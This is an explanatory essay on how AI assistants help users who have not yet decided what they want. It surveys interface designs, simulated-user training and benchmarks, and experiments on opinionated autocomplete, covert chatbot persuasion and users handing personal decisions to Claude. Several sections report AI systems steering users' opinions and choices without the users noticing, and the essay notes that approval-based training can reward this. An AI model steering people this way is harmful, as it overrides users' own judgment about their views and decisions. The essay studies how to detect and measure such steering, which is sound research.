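Ram and colleagues compared these assumptions across 198 systems. They searched eleven human-computer interaction conferences and journals for papers published between January 2016 and August 2026, screened 1,352 records, and kept those about open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They recorded how each design treats the user's intent, because they could not tell from a published description what a system's users had in mind. The review therefore shows which kinds of users designers have planned for, but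 not how common each kind is.

Designers use different methods for the three kinds of gap:

| Assumption about the user | Usual methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained: would accept any reasonable choice, like Cal | Fill in a default the user can edit; turn the open details into controls; guess, and revise the guess as evidence arrives | Sonora adds a sound to a 3D scene and picks its volume and position |
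| Underexpressed: has an answer but has not conveyed it, like Ana | Propose an interpretation to confirm; offer a short list; accept an example instead of a description; ask narrowing questions | Gensors lets parents who can't define their toddler's "mischief" supply pictures of it |
| Indeterminate: has no answer yet but cares about it, like Ben | Ask open questions; generate candidates; build new candidates from whatever the user picks | ImaginationVellum lets designers arrange sketches and images on a canvas to find out what they are after |

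A system for users who already know what they want can look identical on the screen to one for users who don't yet know. VIVID writes four classroom dialogues from a lecture, and the instructor picks the one that fits a purpose they already have. StoryEnsemble generates characters, problems and solutions from very little input, and each choice the user makes shapes the next batch. The two systems fail in different ways. An instructor will notice if none of the four dialogues fits their purpose, although VIVID gives them no way to add one that does. A StoryEnsemble user has no purpose to compare the options with, so they may never realise that a batch was poor.

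Ram and colleagues found that systems of all three kinds tend to produce something and ask the user to react to it, probably because generating drafts now takes so little effort. This suits Ben, but it suits Ana less well because she has to look through drafts until one has a boat, when she could simply type "put the boat in".

Two of the review's findings are in some tension. A large part of the collection deals with details the user hasn't decided, yet most systems work on how to express an outcome and not on whether the user has settled on one. Both can be true if many of the undecided details don't matter to users like Cal, but the review doesn't give counts that would show whether this is so.

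Most systems also use only one method, even though one user may need several. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system could generate varied candidates while the user is unsure, list the undecided details as preferences become clearer, and ask for confirmation once the user's goal is stable. On Monday, Ben would get two openings. On Thursday, after he had chosen the bicycle story, the assistant would ask how long it should be, whereas a system that only generated candidates would still be sending him speeches that leave out his father.

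Ram and colleagues propose this for future systems and have not tested it. A system that switched methods would have to detect whether a user was remembering a preference or forming one. It would also need to use several methods at once for someone like Ben, who is undecided on only one point.

### Who authors an intent

Ram and colleagues also classify systems by who shapes the intent that the system acts on. In SketchGPT, the user shapes it by correcting the system's interpretation of a sketch until it matches what they had in mind. In PrISM-Observer, the system does, by tracking a routine task through the user's smartwatch and intervening when it detects a missed step. In most of the collection, the user and the system both shape the intent. The system may offer candidates, raise considerations that the user had not thought of, or quietly settle details that the user left open.

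The author of an intent need not be the author of the text. An assistant could write every word of Ana's speech, and the intent would still be hers alone if she had decided what the speech should be. If an assistant suggested that Ben end his speech with a moment's silence for his father, and he agreed, it would be a co-author of his intent even if he wrote every word himself.

Few systems record whether an idea came from the user or the system. One that does, CoExploreDS, marks which of them filled in each part of a design problem. Without such a record, users can come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea, which Ram and colleagues call an "induced" intent. A month after the wedding, Ben might sincerely remember the silence as his idea. A record would correct his memory, but it could not show whether he would have thought of the silence on his own or had good reasons for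 adopting it.

### Rewarding a model for what the user discovers

Kim and colleagues trained the language model itself to help undecided users, rather than designing an interface around them. Training requires a score, and nobody can see how far a real person has got in working out what they want, so the researchers built a simulated user whose progress they could measure.

The simulated user's intents form trees that run from vague to specific. For example, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "set indoors". To build the trees, a language model takes a finished story, article or drawing, lists the specific requirements the piece meets, and makes them vaguer step by step. Each piece yields about 27 intents on average, spread over five or six trees. The simulated user starts the conversation knowing only a few of the vaguest intents.

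Let *I*_t be the intents the user has discovered by turn *t*, and let *R*(*I*_t) be the next, more specific ones they could discover. The function φ equals 1 if the assistant's reply *r*_t raises or satisfies an intent *I*′, and 0 otherwise. After each reply,

*I*_(t+1) = *I*_t ∪ {*I*′ ∈ *R*(*I*_t) : φ(*r*_t, *I*′) = 1}

After each reply, the user keeps everything they had already discovered and adds whatever the reply brought up. They can state only what they have discovered, so someone who has got as far as "pet" can't ask for a cat and can only say something like "maybe another type of pet?" They don't know the answer if the assistant asks what type, but they discover that they want a cat if it writes a draft with one in it.

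Related but wrong options also help, each adding 0.25 to a score. Each time the score passes a threshold, the intent moves forward one stage, from undiscovered to emerging and then to discovered. The threshold is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs for each intent. Suppose it is 0.6 for the cat. An assistant that shows one wrong pet per turn needs three turns to reach "emerging" and three more to reach "discovered", but the conversations last only five turns. An assistant that shows three wrong pets per turn adds 0.75 each time and reaches "discovered" in two turns.

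The assistant earns one point for each intent that the user discovers, minus a penalty of up to one point for long replies. In the main training set-up, the penalty starts at 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reaches its maximum at 1,250. A 650-token reply that helps the user discover two intents therefore earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points.

Kim and colleagues had two models reply to the simulated user at every turn and continued each conversation from the higher-scoring reply. They used these conversations to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained some versions to imitate the better replies, some to prefer them to the worse ones, and some to do both. They then trained one version of Qwen further through direct interaction with the simulated user.

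### Why asking did worse than showing

This table gives the percentage of intents that simulated users had discovered after five turns. It leaves out intents that every model uncovered and intents that none did. For each model, it compares the best of the versions without this training with the best of the trained ones:

| Task | Llama, without training | Llama, trained | Qwen, without training | Qwen, trained |
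|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The training helped in five of the six cases, mostly by a few percentage points. Uncovering more intents did not always improve the result. In creative writing, the version of Llama that uncovered the most intents satisfied 28.4% of the most specific intents in its final story, while the untrained model satisfied 30.0%. No version satisfied more than 39% on any task.

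Simply telling a model to help users discover what they want had mixed effects. With that instruction, Qwen offered concrete options, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama mainly asked clarifying questions, and its drawing score fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. CollabLLM, an earlier version of Llama trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, scored below the ordinary model on all three tasks.

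This result partly follows from the rules of the simulation, which don't let the simulated user answer an open question about anything they haven't yet discovered. A real person who is asked what type of pet they want may think for a moment and say "a cat". Questions do fail with real people, as when the sweater shoppers asked for examples instead of answering. But the simulation can't measure how often this happens, because Kim and colleagues built the failure into its rules.

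An assistant can also offer options too often. Kim and colleagues sorted creative-writing replies into those that explored, by offering several options or asking a question, and those that developed a single draft. The untrained Qwen almost always kept revising one draft. The version trained only to imitate good replies explored too much, doing so at every turn in 43% of three-turn stretches. The most successful version did both, since settling on one option can reveal more specific choices. Ben, for example, could worry about the last line of his bicycle story only after choosing that story.

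There is some evidence that training a model to help Ben does not make it worse at helping Ana. Kim and colleagues also tested a trained Llama on a simulated user who had a complete article in mind and only had to describe it. The trained Llama's final documents resembled the article more closely than those of the ordinary model or CollabLLM.

### How real writers responded

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. These participants had no tree of intents and no finished piece to match. They chose a topic from a list, exchanged at least eight messages with the model, and rated the experience out of ten.

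Of the people who used the trained model, 84% gave a rating of eight or more, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary model with an instruction to help users discover their intent. If the groups were equal in size, these figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained and ordinary models differed by one person. The trained model's users also spent less time on the task, rated their final texts higher and were satisfied earlier in the conversation. The model that had only the instruction scored lowest, and its users complained that it "wasted time" before starting to write.

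One participant wrote that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". Satisfaction ratings cannot show whether the model inferred a taste the participant already had or suggested one that they then adopted.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Kim and colleagues' simulated user can discover any intent by seeing it in a draft. Saracay and colleagues argue that real users cannot discover every intent this way, because some choices require knowledge. For example, a shopper can look at a viscose shirt and a lyocell shirt without learning why anyone would prefer one fabric.

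CoPref, a model of a shopper, uses three categories from economics. A shopper can state their preference about a *search* feature, such as price, when asked. They can judge an *experience* feature only after seeing examples, and a *credence* feature, such as the choice of fabric, only after a technical explanation. In the model, a question lets the shopper express preferences about search features only. Examples let them do so for search and experience features, and an explanation for search and credence features. The same feature can belong to different categories for different people, as it did for the 25 sweater shoppers.

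In that study, participants stated a preference after 75% of the explanations they asked for, slightly less often than after examples. Saracay and colleagues counted an immediate "I don't care" as a settled preference, just as they counted naming a neckline, so their figures for people who could answer directly include both people like Cal and people like Ana. But they did not count "I don't care" as a preference if someone said it after seeing examples. In some cases where the help seemed to fail, people may therefore have discovered that they had no preference.

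CoShop turns this model into a test. Each of its 300 simulated shoppers comes from a real person's records of buying clothes or of rating films or books. The target is the last item the person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts with only a few preferences, and the assistant has up to five turns to talk with the shopper and show them items. The assistant then searches the catalogue by itself and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences the conversation has unlocked, and the pair succeeds if it is the target.

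Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all of the shopper's preferences at the start, but it and the shopper succeeded only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper develop them. GPT-5.2 and the shopper succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions were enough to develop every preference, but only 27.7% of the time when some preferences needed examples or explanations. Newer models may do better, but the models in this test were already good at searching.

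Saracay and colleagues identify two ways the pairs failed. Some assistants wrote reports that left out or misdescribed important features, so the shopper could not recognise the right item among the five. More often, the shopper still had too few preferences after the conversation to tell the items apart. With clothes, GPT-5.2 recommended the target 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. The lack of preferences also made the search harder, because the assistant had fewer criteria to search with.

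The assistants' habits explain much of this. They asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered explanations, so credence features stayed locked. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. GPT-5.2 also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and searched on its own instead. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, had the highest average score, 36%. It typically used all five turns and unlocked the most preferences.

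GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46% when Saracay and colleagues replaced its item descriptions with complete lists of each item's features. The gain may be smaller with real shoppers. A CoPref shopper forms a preference the first time a message mentions a feature in the right way, but a real shopper who received dozens of features per dress would probably stop reading.

The simulated shoppers also have preferences about too many features. CoPref derives each shopper's preferences from the item a real person bought, so all 100 clothes shoppers have a preference about detachable hoods, though most of the real buyers had probably never thought about them.

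### An answer chosen before the conversation starts

In both simulations, the researchers know what the user wants before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues take it from a finished piece of work, and Saracay and colleagues take it from a purchase or a rating. The user becomes more aware of it during the conversation, which makes these simulations more realistic than tests in which the user already knows everything but hasn't said it. They model Ana well when she can recognise a taste that she can't describe, but they model Ben poorly.

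Suppose Kim and colleagues' method built a tree from a real wedding speech about the speaker's late father. The simulated Ben could then discover that he wanted his father in the speech. An assistant that wrote one opening with his father and one without would earn a point, and so would an assistant that wrote only the opening with him. If the tree instead came from a lighthearted speech that left the father out, the first assistant would still earn a point, but the second would earn nothing. This gives assistants a good reason to show both openings. But each simulated Ben can reach only one decision, although the real Ben could sensibly make either.

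An assistant also can't change what a simulated user ends up wanting. If the tree contains a cat, an assistant that keeps recommending dogs will eventually lead the user to cats, because of the near-miss rule, whereas a real person might come to want a dog. An assistant that practises on simulated users therefore gets no penalty for pushing them.

Both teams acknowledge assuming that users already have a latent intent. Kim and colleagues write that they "model discovery rather than construction", and that their assistant can bring up only what users are already inclined towards. Saracay and colleagues use the word "construct" for what their shoppers do, but they also assume that each shopper has "some latent target item" in mind.

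Users in both simulations also only add preferences and never reverse them. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption against the 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, such as a writer who asked for free verse and later for rhyme. This supports the assumption for short writing tasks, although the sessions averaged about 15 minutes and the stakes were low. The check doesn't help with the fixed answer, because someone who never reverses a preference could still have settled on something else. For example, if Ben sees only openings about his father and grows fond of them, his conversation will contain no reversal.

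*AcCoRD* allows for more kinds of change. Its simulated users form some preferences only when the assistant mentions a feature, and must give up others for a fallback. These two kinds of preference were the hardest for all five models, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences in fewer than 30% of cases. But each shopping scenario is built around a randomly chosen product, so shoppers can form new preferences only for features that product has, and it always meets their fallback preferences.

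If Ben had no fixed answer and the assistant still earned a point for each intent he settled, it would earn the same for talking him into either speech, and it would score best by doing so quickly. A simulation of real indecision would therefore need to score the assistant differently.

### Simulated users who are too easy to help

Even with a fixed answer, simulated users don't behave much like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they are wordy and uniformly polite. When GPT-4o played a customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of messages from real people. The paper concludes that simulated users create an "easy mode" for the assistants being tested.

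Real users also react when an assistant disagrees with them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), the main simulated user, a GPT model, adjusted its pushback much less than real people did and tended to repeat its request. Two Claude models came closer to real behaviour. An assistant might reasonably question Ben's first idea, but if it had practised only on users who repeat themselves, it would have had little chance to learn when such a question helps him think and when it annoys him.

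Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters when training an assistant. They trained copies of one small model with different simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the results. The assistant trained with a language model instructed to act like a user beat the original model 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages beat the original 58.1% of the time. On a separate automated test, the advantage of using the fine-tuned simulator over the instructed one was largest in creative writing and too small to be clear in mathematics and coding.

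Realistic simulated users therefore seem to matter most for open-ended work, where people are most likely to be undecided. But even Suh and colleagues' better simulated users pursue a fixed goal, which a language model wrote by summarising a complete real conversation, including everything the person came to want along the way. If Ben's conversation were in the data, the simulated Ben would start with the decision that the real Ben had needed the conversation to make.

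### Mathematicians who refined their goals by experiment

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians three months with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites a computer program to raise its score. The mathematicians used it on their own research problems, for which nobody had chosen the answer in advance, and set up more than 2,300 experiments. For each experiment, they had to supply a description of the problem, a starting program and a function that scores every new program.

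Writing the scoring function often forced the mathematicians to work out what they meant by progress. One wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional versions of flat planes) as possible. AlphaEvolve found the easy solution and then got stuck, because the score didn't show when it was getting closer to a better one. The mathematician and a member of the team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", so they considered a heavy penalty for every edge missed.

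Bäuerle and colleagues use the term *intentmaking* for discovering, defining and refining a goal by interacting with the system. It alternates with *sensemaking*, or interpreting the results. A bad result could show a user what their instructions had left out. For example, one program raised its score by changing what "length" meant for a list, and the user then had to close a loophole they had not anticipated.

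Full experiments could run for days, so the interface let users try a set-up quickly first. One participant chose not to think for long about what they wanted, because "it would be easier to see what it guessed" and correct that. Ben did much the same when he spent a day treating the bicycle story as his speech.

The mathematicians, however, were less undecided than Ben. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, users typically began with a clear mathematical objective, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one, but lacked a way to express it that AlphaEvolve could search with. In *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, Nielsen distinguishes three layers of intent: a broad aspiration, the criteria that make it workable, and the form that the system can optimise. He concludes that the user's goal itself evolves. But most of the study's examples concern the last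 two layers, where users were often finding better ways to state an aim they already had.

Some of those choices were still real decisions. If no program ever cuts every edge, someone has to decide whether a solution that cuts 99% of them is worth having, because the original objective doesn't specify this.

The participants have published several papers from this work, so the experiments were useful to them. But the study has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the interface contributed. Participants also had no strict limits on computing, and people who paid for every run might have thought longer before starting one. Once the participants had settled on a score, AlphaEvolve could check thousands of programs against it without their involvement, whereas Ben has to read every draft himself.

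## Steering the undecided, and how to judge the help they get

The drafts Ben reads can change what he comes to want. Suppose his assistant first shows him a tribute to his father, asks what his father was like at parties, and keeps a line about his father in every later draft unless Ben deletes it. If Ana's assistant pushed an earnest speech in the same way, she would notice, because she already wants something else. Ben has no preference on this point to judge the drafts against, so the first one may become his standard for the rest.

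If he gives the tribute and is glad he did, that won't show whether the assistant helped him decide or decided for him.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Autocomplete is a convenient way to study this kind of influence because it suggests words to people who are still deciding what to say. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue that it is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

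Their opinions moved too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took only about six minutes.

Few people noticed the bias. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People seem to notice bias partly because it contradicts their views, and an undecided person has no view for it to contradict.

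Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm attitudes may infer their opinion from what they have just written. Their experiment can't show whether these people's opinions changed the most, because the researchers did not measure opinions beforehand, to avoid committing anyone to a view. They asked participants afterwards to recall their earlier opinions, but the assistant had influenced those recollections too.

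A later study did measure opinions in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The suggestions had more effect than a list of the same arguments, and they shifted the views of even the 30% or so of users who accepted no suggestions. In the second experiment, 1,097 people had given their views weeks earlier on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. They also moved towards the autocomplete's position, and warning them about its bias made no difference.

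In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer had finished a thought, so people stopped coming up with ideas and started checking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could change anything.

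Checking whether Ben agrees with a line doesn't help him much. He could agree with one about how much he misses his father and also with one about keeping the day light, so he will accept whichever he sees first.

The freedom to edit may not protect people much either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults wrote their opinions on political questions, then received AI-written versions to edit until the text expressed what they thought. They made changes only 23% of the time. Some versions may have needed no changes, but these writers had at least worked out a view first, which undecided people have not done.

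Few of these experiments include a separate analysis of undecided people, and some rule them out. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated their agreement with various opinions before and after reading an AI comment. Agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65.2%, and people with weaker initial beliefs shifted more. But the slider had no neutral position, so undecided participants had to lean one way before reading the comment.

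### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much longer experiment found far less influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They told it to keep each argument to a sentence or two, and to make one only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

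After eight weeks of this, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The result suggests that a company would struggle to change people's politics by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. Even among users who did see the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a full discussion.

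Ben, however, has asked for help with the question on which the assistant might steer him, so that question will come up constantly. The same team ran a side test that is closer to his situation. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which quietly favoured social media in some users' conversations, and those users' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

The main experiment also included few people without a view. Only 99 of the 1,422 people in the covert group were neutral at the start, and a neutral answer could come from someone like Ben, someone like Cal, or someone who had never heard of the policy. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and the covert arguments worked no better on people who started near the middle of the scale. This is some evidence that weak views are not especially easy to change. The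 open conversation may have had more effect on people near the middle, but that result depended on the method of analysis.

None of the participants had to choose anything, either. To test Ben's case better, researchers could recruit people facing a real decision, ask whether they had made it and whether they cared, and then randomly vary which option the assistant presented first.

### When people hand over personal decisions

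People do bring decisions like Ben's to AI assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with Claude's, or lead them to hand over actions that ought to express their own values.

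Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In some of these cases, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them word for word. Some users regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

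Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average, but ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. A company that trains its model on immediate approval could therefore reward the model for taking over people's decisions.

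The study's definitions don't fully cover Ben's case. Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment inauthentic if it conflicts with the person's own values, meaning their lasting principles. Ben loves his father and wants his sister to enjoy her day, and either speech is compatible with both, so an assistant could push him into either one without making him act against his principles.

Their measure is more useful here because it rates how much of the judgment the user hands over to the assistant. They give their best rating to an assistant that helps the user clarify their values and offers several perspectives. A judge can apply that standard to Ben's conversation without knowing which speech he should give.

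### Judging how Ben reached his choice

A judge can first check whether Ben understood his options. Trials of decision aids do this with a quiz, and an assistant could ask him what he would give up by choosing each speech. But whoever writes the quiz decides which options it covers. Ben could answer every question about the tribute and the light-hearted speech without learning that he could tell one short story about his father instead.

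The speech should also respect what he had already settled. If he writes down his requirements at the start, anyone can check the result against them. But an assistant could get around this check by adding to the list. It might ask, "You'd want to keep things cheerful, wouldn't you?" and record his "yes" as a requirement. That would nearly settle the question of his father before he has seen a draft.

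A stronger test is to vary the order of the options, which can reveal steering as well as a lack of firm preferences. Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 people in Ben's position the speech with the father first, and 70% of them choose it. It shows another 1,000 the speech without him first, and only 50% choose to mention him. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the order affects the choices of at least 20% of people. If nobody reacts against the first speech they see, the figures break down like this:

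- 50% would mention their father whichever speech came first
- 30% would leave him out whichever came first
- 20% would choose whichever speech came first

If some people do react against the first speech, the order affects more than 20%, because opposite effects partly cancel out in the totals.

An assistant can pass this test by pushing so hard that the order stops mattering. If it praises the tribute warmly enough, 95% of both groups may choose the tribute. Comparing its users with people who had a different assistant, a friend or a plain list of options would reveal the push, unless the other helper favored the same option. But some differences between helpers are legitimate. Ben's mother might change his mind because she knows something the assistant doesn't.

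### Giving reasons for a choice

Ben should be able to explain his decision if he has thought about it, but people can also explain choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then asked people to explain their choice while showing them the chosen photograph, which they had sometimes secretly swapped for the rejected one.

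According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people usually didn't notice when the face they had chosen was swapped for one they had turned down, and they gave reasons for choosing it. Researchers call this *choice blindness*. These explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in features such as certainty and emotion. *Magic on the Menu* describes a later version in a supermarket, where researchers secretly turned over double-ended jars of jam, so that shoppers who tasted their favourite again got the other jam and explained why they preferred it.

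Choosing between faces or jams is quick and little is at stake, so someone who misses a swap may not have cared much which one they got. Ben would notice if his father disappeared from the speech. But an assistant could talk him into the tribute and supply reasons that he then repeats sincerely. Asking him to make the best case for the other speech is a harder test, though an assistant could coach him for that too.

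### Whether the choice lasts

A decision that Ben still stands by a month later seems more trustworthy than one he abandons overnight, though the act of choosing may itself make people like what they chose. This effect is hard to test for, because someone who picks one of two items they rated equally may have liked it slightly more all along. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that researchers can avoid the problem by having people choose blindly, so that the choice can't reflect an earlier preference.

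Such experiments have had mixed results. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes one in which people rated options more highly after an arbitrary choice, but only if they thought they had made the choice themselves. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no such change among 44 people who chose blindly between pictures of landscapes, and notes that the effect is small in any case.

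Steering can last too, which is the more serious problem. When Velez and colleagues surveyed people three weeks after the social media conversations, the shift was still 0.101 standard deviations, about 60% of its original size. So Ben's choice could last a month either because he thought it through or because the assistant was persuasive.

### Keeping a record of who proposed what

A record of where ideas came from has to include everything the assistant showed, because people can absorb suggestions without accepting them. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier social media experiment and found that people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after allowing for text they had accepted. If Ben ignores three drafts about his father and then writes his own, a record of only the accepted text would list him as the sole source.

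Even a complete record can be misleading, because it doesn't show the options the assistant never offered, and an assistant can ask leading questions until Ben voices the idea himself.

### Borrowing measures from medicine

Researchers who study medical decisions often measure *decisional conflict*, or how uncertain, uninformed and unclear about their values people feel. An assistant could quickly lower Ben's score by confidently telling him what to do. Good help might raise it for a while, for example if the assistant points out that his mother may find the tribute painful.

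Regret is hard to interpret because Ben gives only one speech and never finds out how the other would have gone. People may also feel no regret because they are still mistaken. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs confirmed by Claude still held them afterward.

Another common measure is whether a choice agrees with the person's stated values. Researchers ask people how much various considerations matter to them, then check whether the choice fits the answers. But a helper can influence both. Earlier, Ben's values committed him only to giving his father a weight between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose he names an exact weight after talking to the assistant, and that the number depends on what they talked about:

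| Topic of conversation | Weight Ben then gives his father | Value of the speech with his father | Value of the speech without him |
|---|---|---|---|
| His father's letters | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| The party | 0.35 | 5.75 | 6.25 |

After the first conversation Ben chooses the tribute, and after the second he leaves his father out. Both choices are fully consistent with his stated values. Asking for the weight before the conversation would solve this problem for someone who already had a weight in mind, but Ben would have to make up a number.

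An assistant that pushes people firmly towards one speech could do well on all three measures. Steering is much harder to miss in a comparison of randomly assigned helpers, so a company worried about it should start with one.

### If no helper can be neutral

Someone might object that these standards are impossible to meet, because every helper influences the people it helps. One draft has to come first, and Bhat and colleagues point out that any assistant must choose which framings and arguments to present. Leaving out Ben's father to avoid influencing Ben would also influence him.

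People can change their minds even after a balanced conversation. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a study of 83 people. In it, 31% of those who talked to a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them. Some of these people might have changed their minds without a chatbot.

Influence is unavoidable, as the objection says, but its amount and direction still matter. An assistant that randomly picks which opening to show first will influence Ben, but it won't push all its users the same way. It can also make an equally good case for each speech. These steps are probably more useful than a label saying the assistant may be biased, since warnings did little in the autocomplete experiment.

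### When deciding is not worth the trouble

Too much care for people like Ben can waste the time of people like Cal. Suppose 100 people ask for a speech, and 20 of them are undecided about something that matters to them while the other 80 would accept any decent version. If the assistant takes everyone through a five-minute comparison, it uses 500 minutes to help 20 people. If it first spends ten seconds asking each person whether they want to make the choice themselves, all of them answer accurately, and only those 20 go through the comparison, the total falls to about 117 minutes.

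People may also want to hand over choices they do care about. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself, and suggest that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Ben may be too tired or sad to compare two speeches about his father. If he says, "You choose, I can't face it," the assistant should not insist on asking more questions. It can write one version, tell him what it decided to say about his father, and offer to change it.
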